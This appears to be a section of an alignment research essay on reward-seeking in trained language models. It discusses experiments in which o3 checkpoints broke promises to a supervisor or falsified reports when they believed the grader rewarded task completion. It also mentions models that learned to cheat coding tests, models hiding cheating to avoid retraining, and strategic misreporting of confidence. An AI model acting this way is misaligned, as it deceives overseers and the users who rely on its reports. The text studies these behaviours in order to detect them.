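### Rules that change between training runs

A developer bound to its audit rule during one training run can still write a different rule for the next. If confessions reveal a common form of cheating, the developer will want to train it away, and may be tempted to use the confessions to find the cases to penalise.

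Unlike a model that simply repeats what earned it rewards, a model that reasons about its training might anticipate that its confessions could lead to later changes in its behaviour, and could keep quiet now to prevent them. A promise not to penalise confessions would then have to cover future training runs as well.

The old rule can also affect models after it has been replaced. If the next training run starts from the same model, the habits learned under the old rule remain until new rewards change them. The new model's training data may also include documents that describe the old rule.

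### Does training produce a calculating player?

A proof that honesty is the best response to a rule doesn't show that training will produce honesty. The economic models assume an agent that works out its best response, whereas training starts with the model's existing behaviour and strengthens the attempts that score well. A profitable lie may never be learned because the model never tries it, and the same can happen to an honest response. A model can also earn high rewards through habits such as checking its code or sounding confident, without representing how the grader assigns rewards.

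Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide opposing evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied whether a model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

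Both preferences had to change because, in earlier attempts that changed only one, the model inferred that others shared it. A model that learned only that the grader liked a certain style of code might use that style because it inferred that users liked it too.

In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task.

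| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A player that cared only about the grader's approval and fully believed the documents would have scored 100% and 0% in the two columns. The model's gap between them grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run, so the later version was much closer to such a player. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar change.

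The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral weight, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users, the leadership or the law. Choices changed little across versions when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which suggests later versions hadn't simply become better at following whatever they read.

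Højmark and colleagues also evaluated models that other researchers had trained on programming tasks, during which the models learned to cheat the tests. On one measure of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model focus on its grader, and these two results alone don't show why they differ.

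One possibility is the variety of the training tasks. The toy model in *Physics of RL* compares narrow habits that earn rewards only on certain tasks with a general strategy that works on all of them, which is to reason about what the grader will reward. In this model, if the tasks are varied enough, the general strategy becomes dominant even if it is rarely used at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

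The economic models are more relevant to a language model that considers how it will be graded, because it may respond to the terms of a query rule even in situations it never met in training. It may act without asking if it believes that the grader penalises queries and rarely audits, or be honest if it believes that honesty earns more reward. But it responds to its beliefs about the rule, which may be wrong. It may also have no reason to admit doubt once it concludes that nobody is grading it.

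### Telling a lie from a mistake

An agent that claims 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time may be sincerely overconfident, or it may have learned to report high confidence whatever it believes. It may also be strategically understating its uncertainty because it expects a high figure to earn a higher reward. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by changing what the agent thinks the grader rewards and estimating its belief independently of what it reports.

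Højmark and colleagues' method suits the first part. One copy of the agent would learn from documents that the grader rewards confident reports and penalises queries, while the developer wants candid ones. The other copy would learn the reverse. Both would then do the same tasks, on which the original agent is right 60% of the time. In the simplest case, the results would look like this:

| Explanation | Stated confidence if the grader rewards confidence | Stated confidence if the grader rewards candour | Separate estimate of belief |
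|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere overconfidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Learned habit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Strategic understatement | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The experiment needs both the documents and the estimate of belief. The documents alone can't distinguish a habit from sincere overconfidence, because neither depends on what the agent thinks the grader wants, and the estimate alone can't distinguish a habit from a strategy. The experiment should also compare the two copies' accuracy, in case the documents changed how well each copy did the tasks.

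Estimating the belief is harder. The researchers could use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, but Damani and colleagues found these far too high on average, because a model usually settles on an answer while reasoning and then writes it down with near certainty. The researchers could instead have the model solve each problem many times from the beginning and count how often it reaches the same answer, although a model can repeat the same mistake. They could also avoid estimating the belief, as Arghal and colleagues did, by telling the agent its true chance of success. This would reveal strategic reports but not whether training had distorted the agent's own judgement.

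Varying the fee would be a further check. With a 10% audit rate and a penalty of 50, a calculating agent should ask when its belief is below 0.9 if the fee is 0.5, and below 0.98 if the fee is 0.1. A sincerely overconfident agent that calculates would also respond to the fee, but its cut-offs would match the formula only when compared with its inflated beliefs. An agent that asks out of habit would ask equally often at both fees.

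If the test found no difference between the two copies, the result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and the models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task. A capable model might also suspect that somebody had planted the belief. The researchers should therefore first run the test on models they have deliberately trained to exaggerate for the grader, to confirm that it can detect strategic reports.
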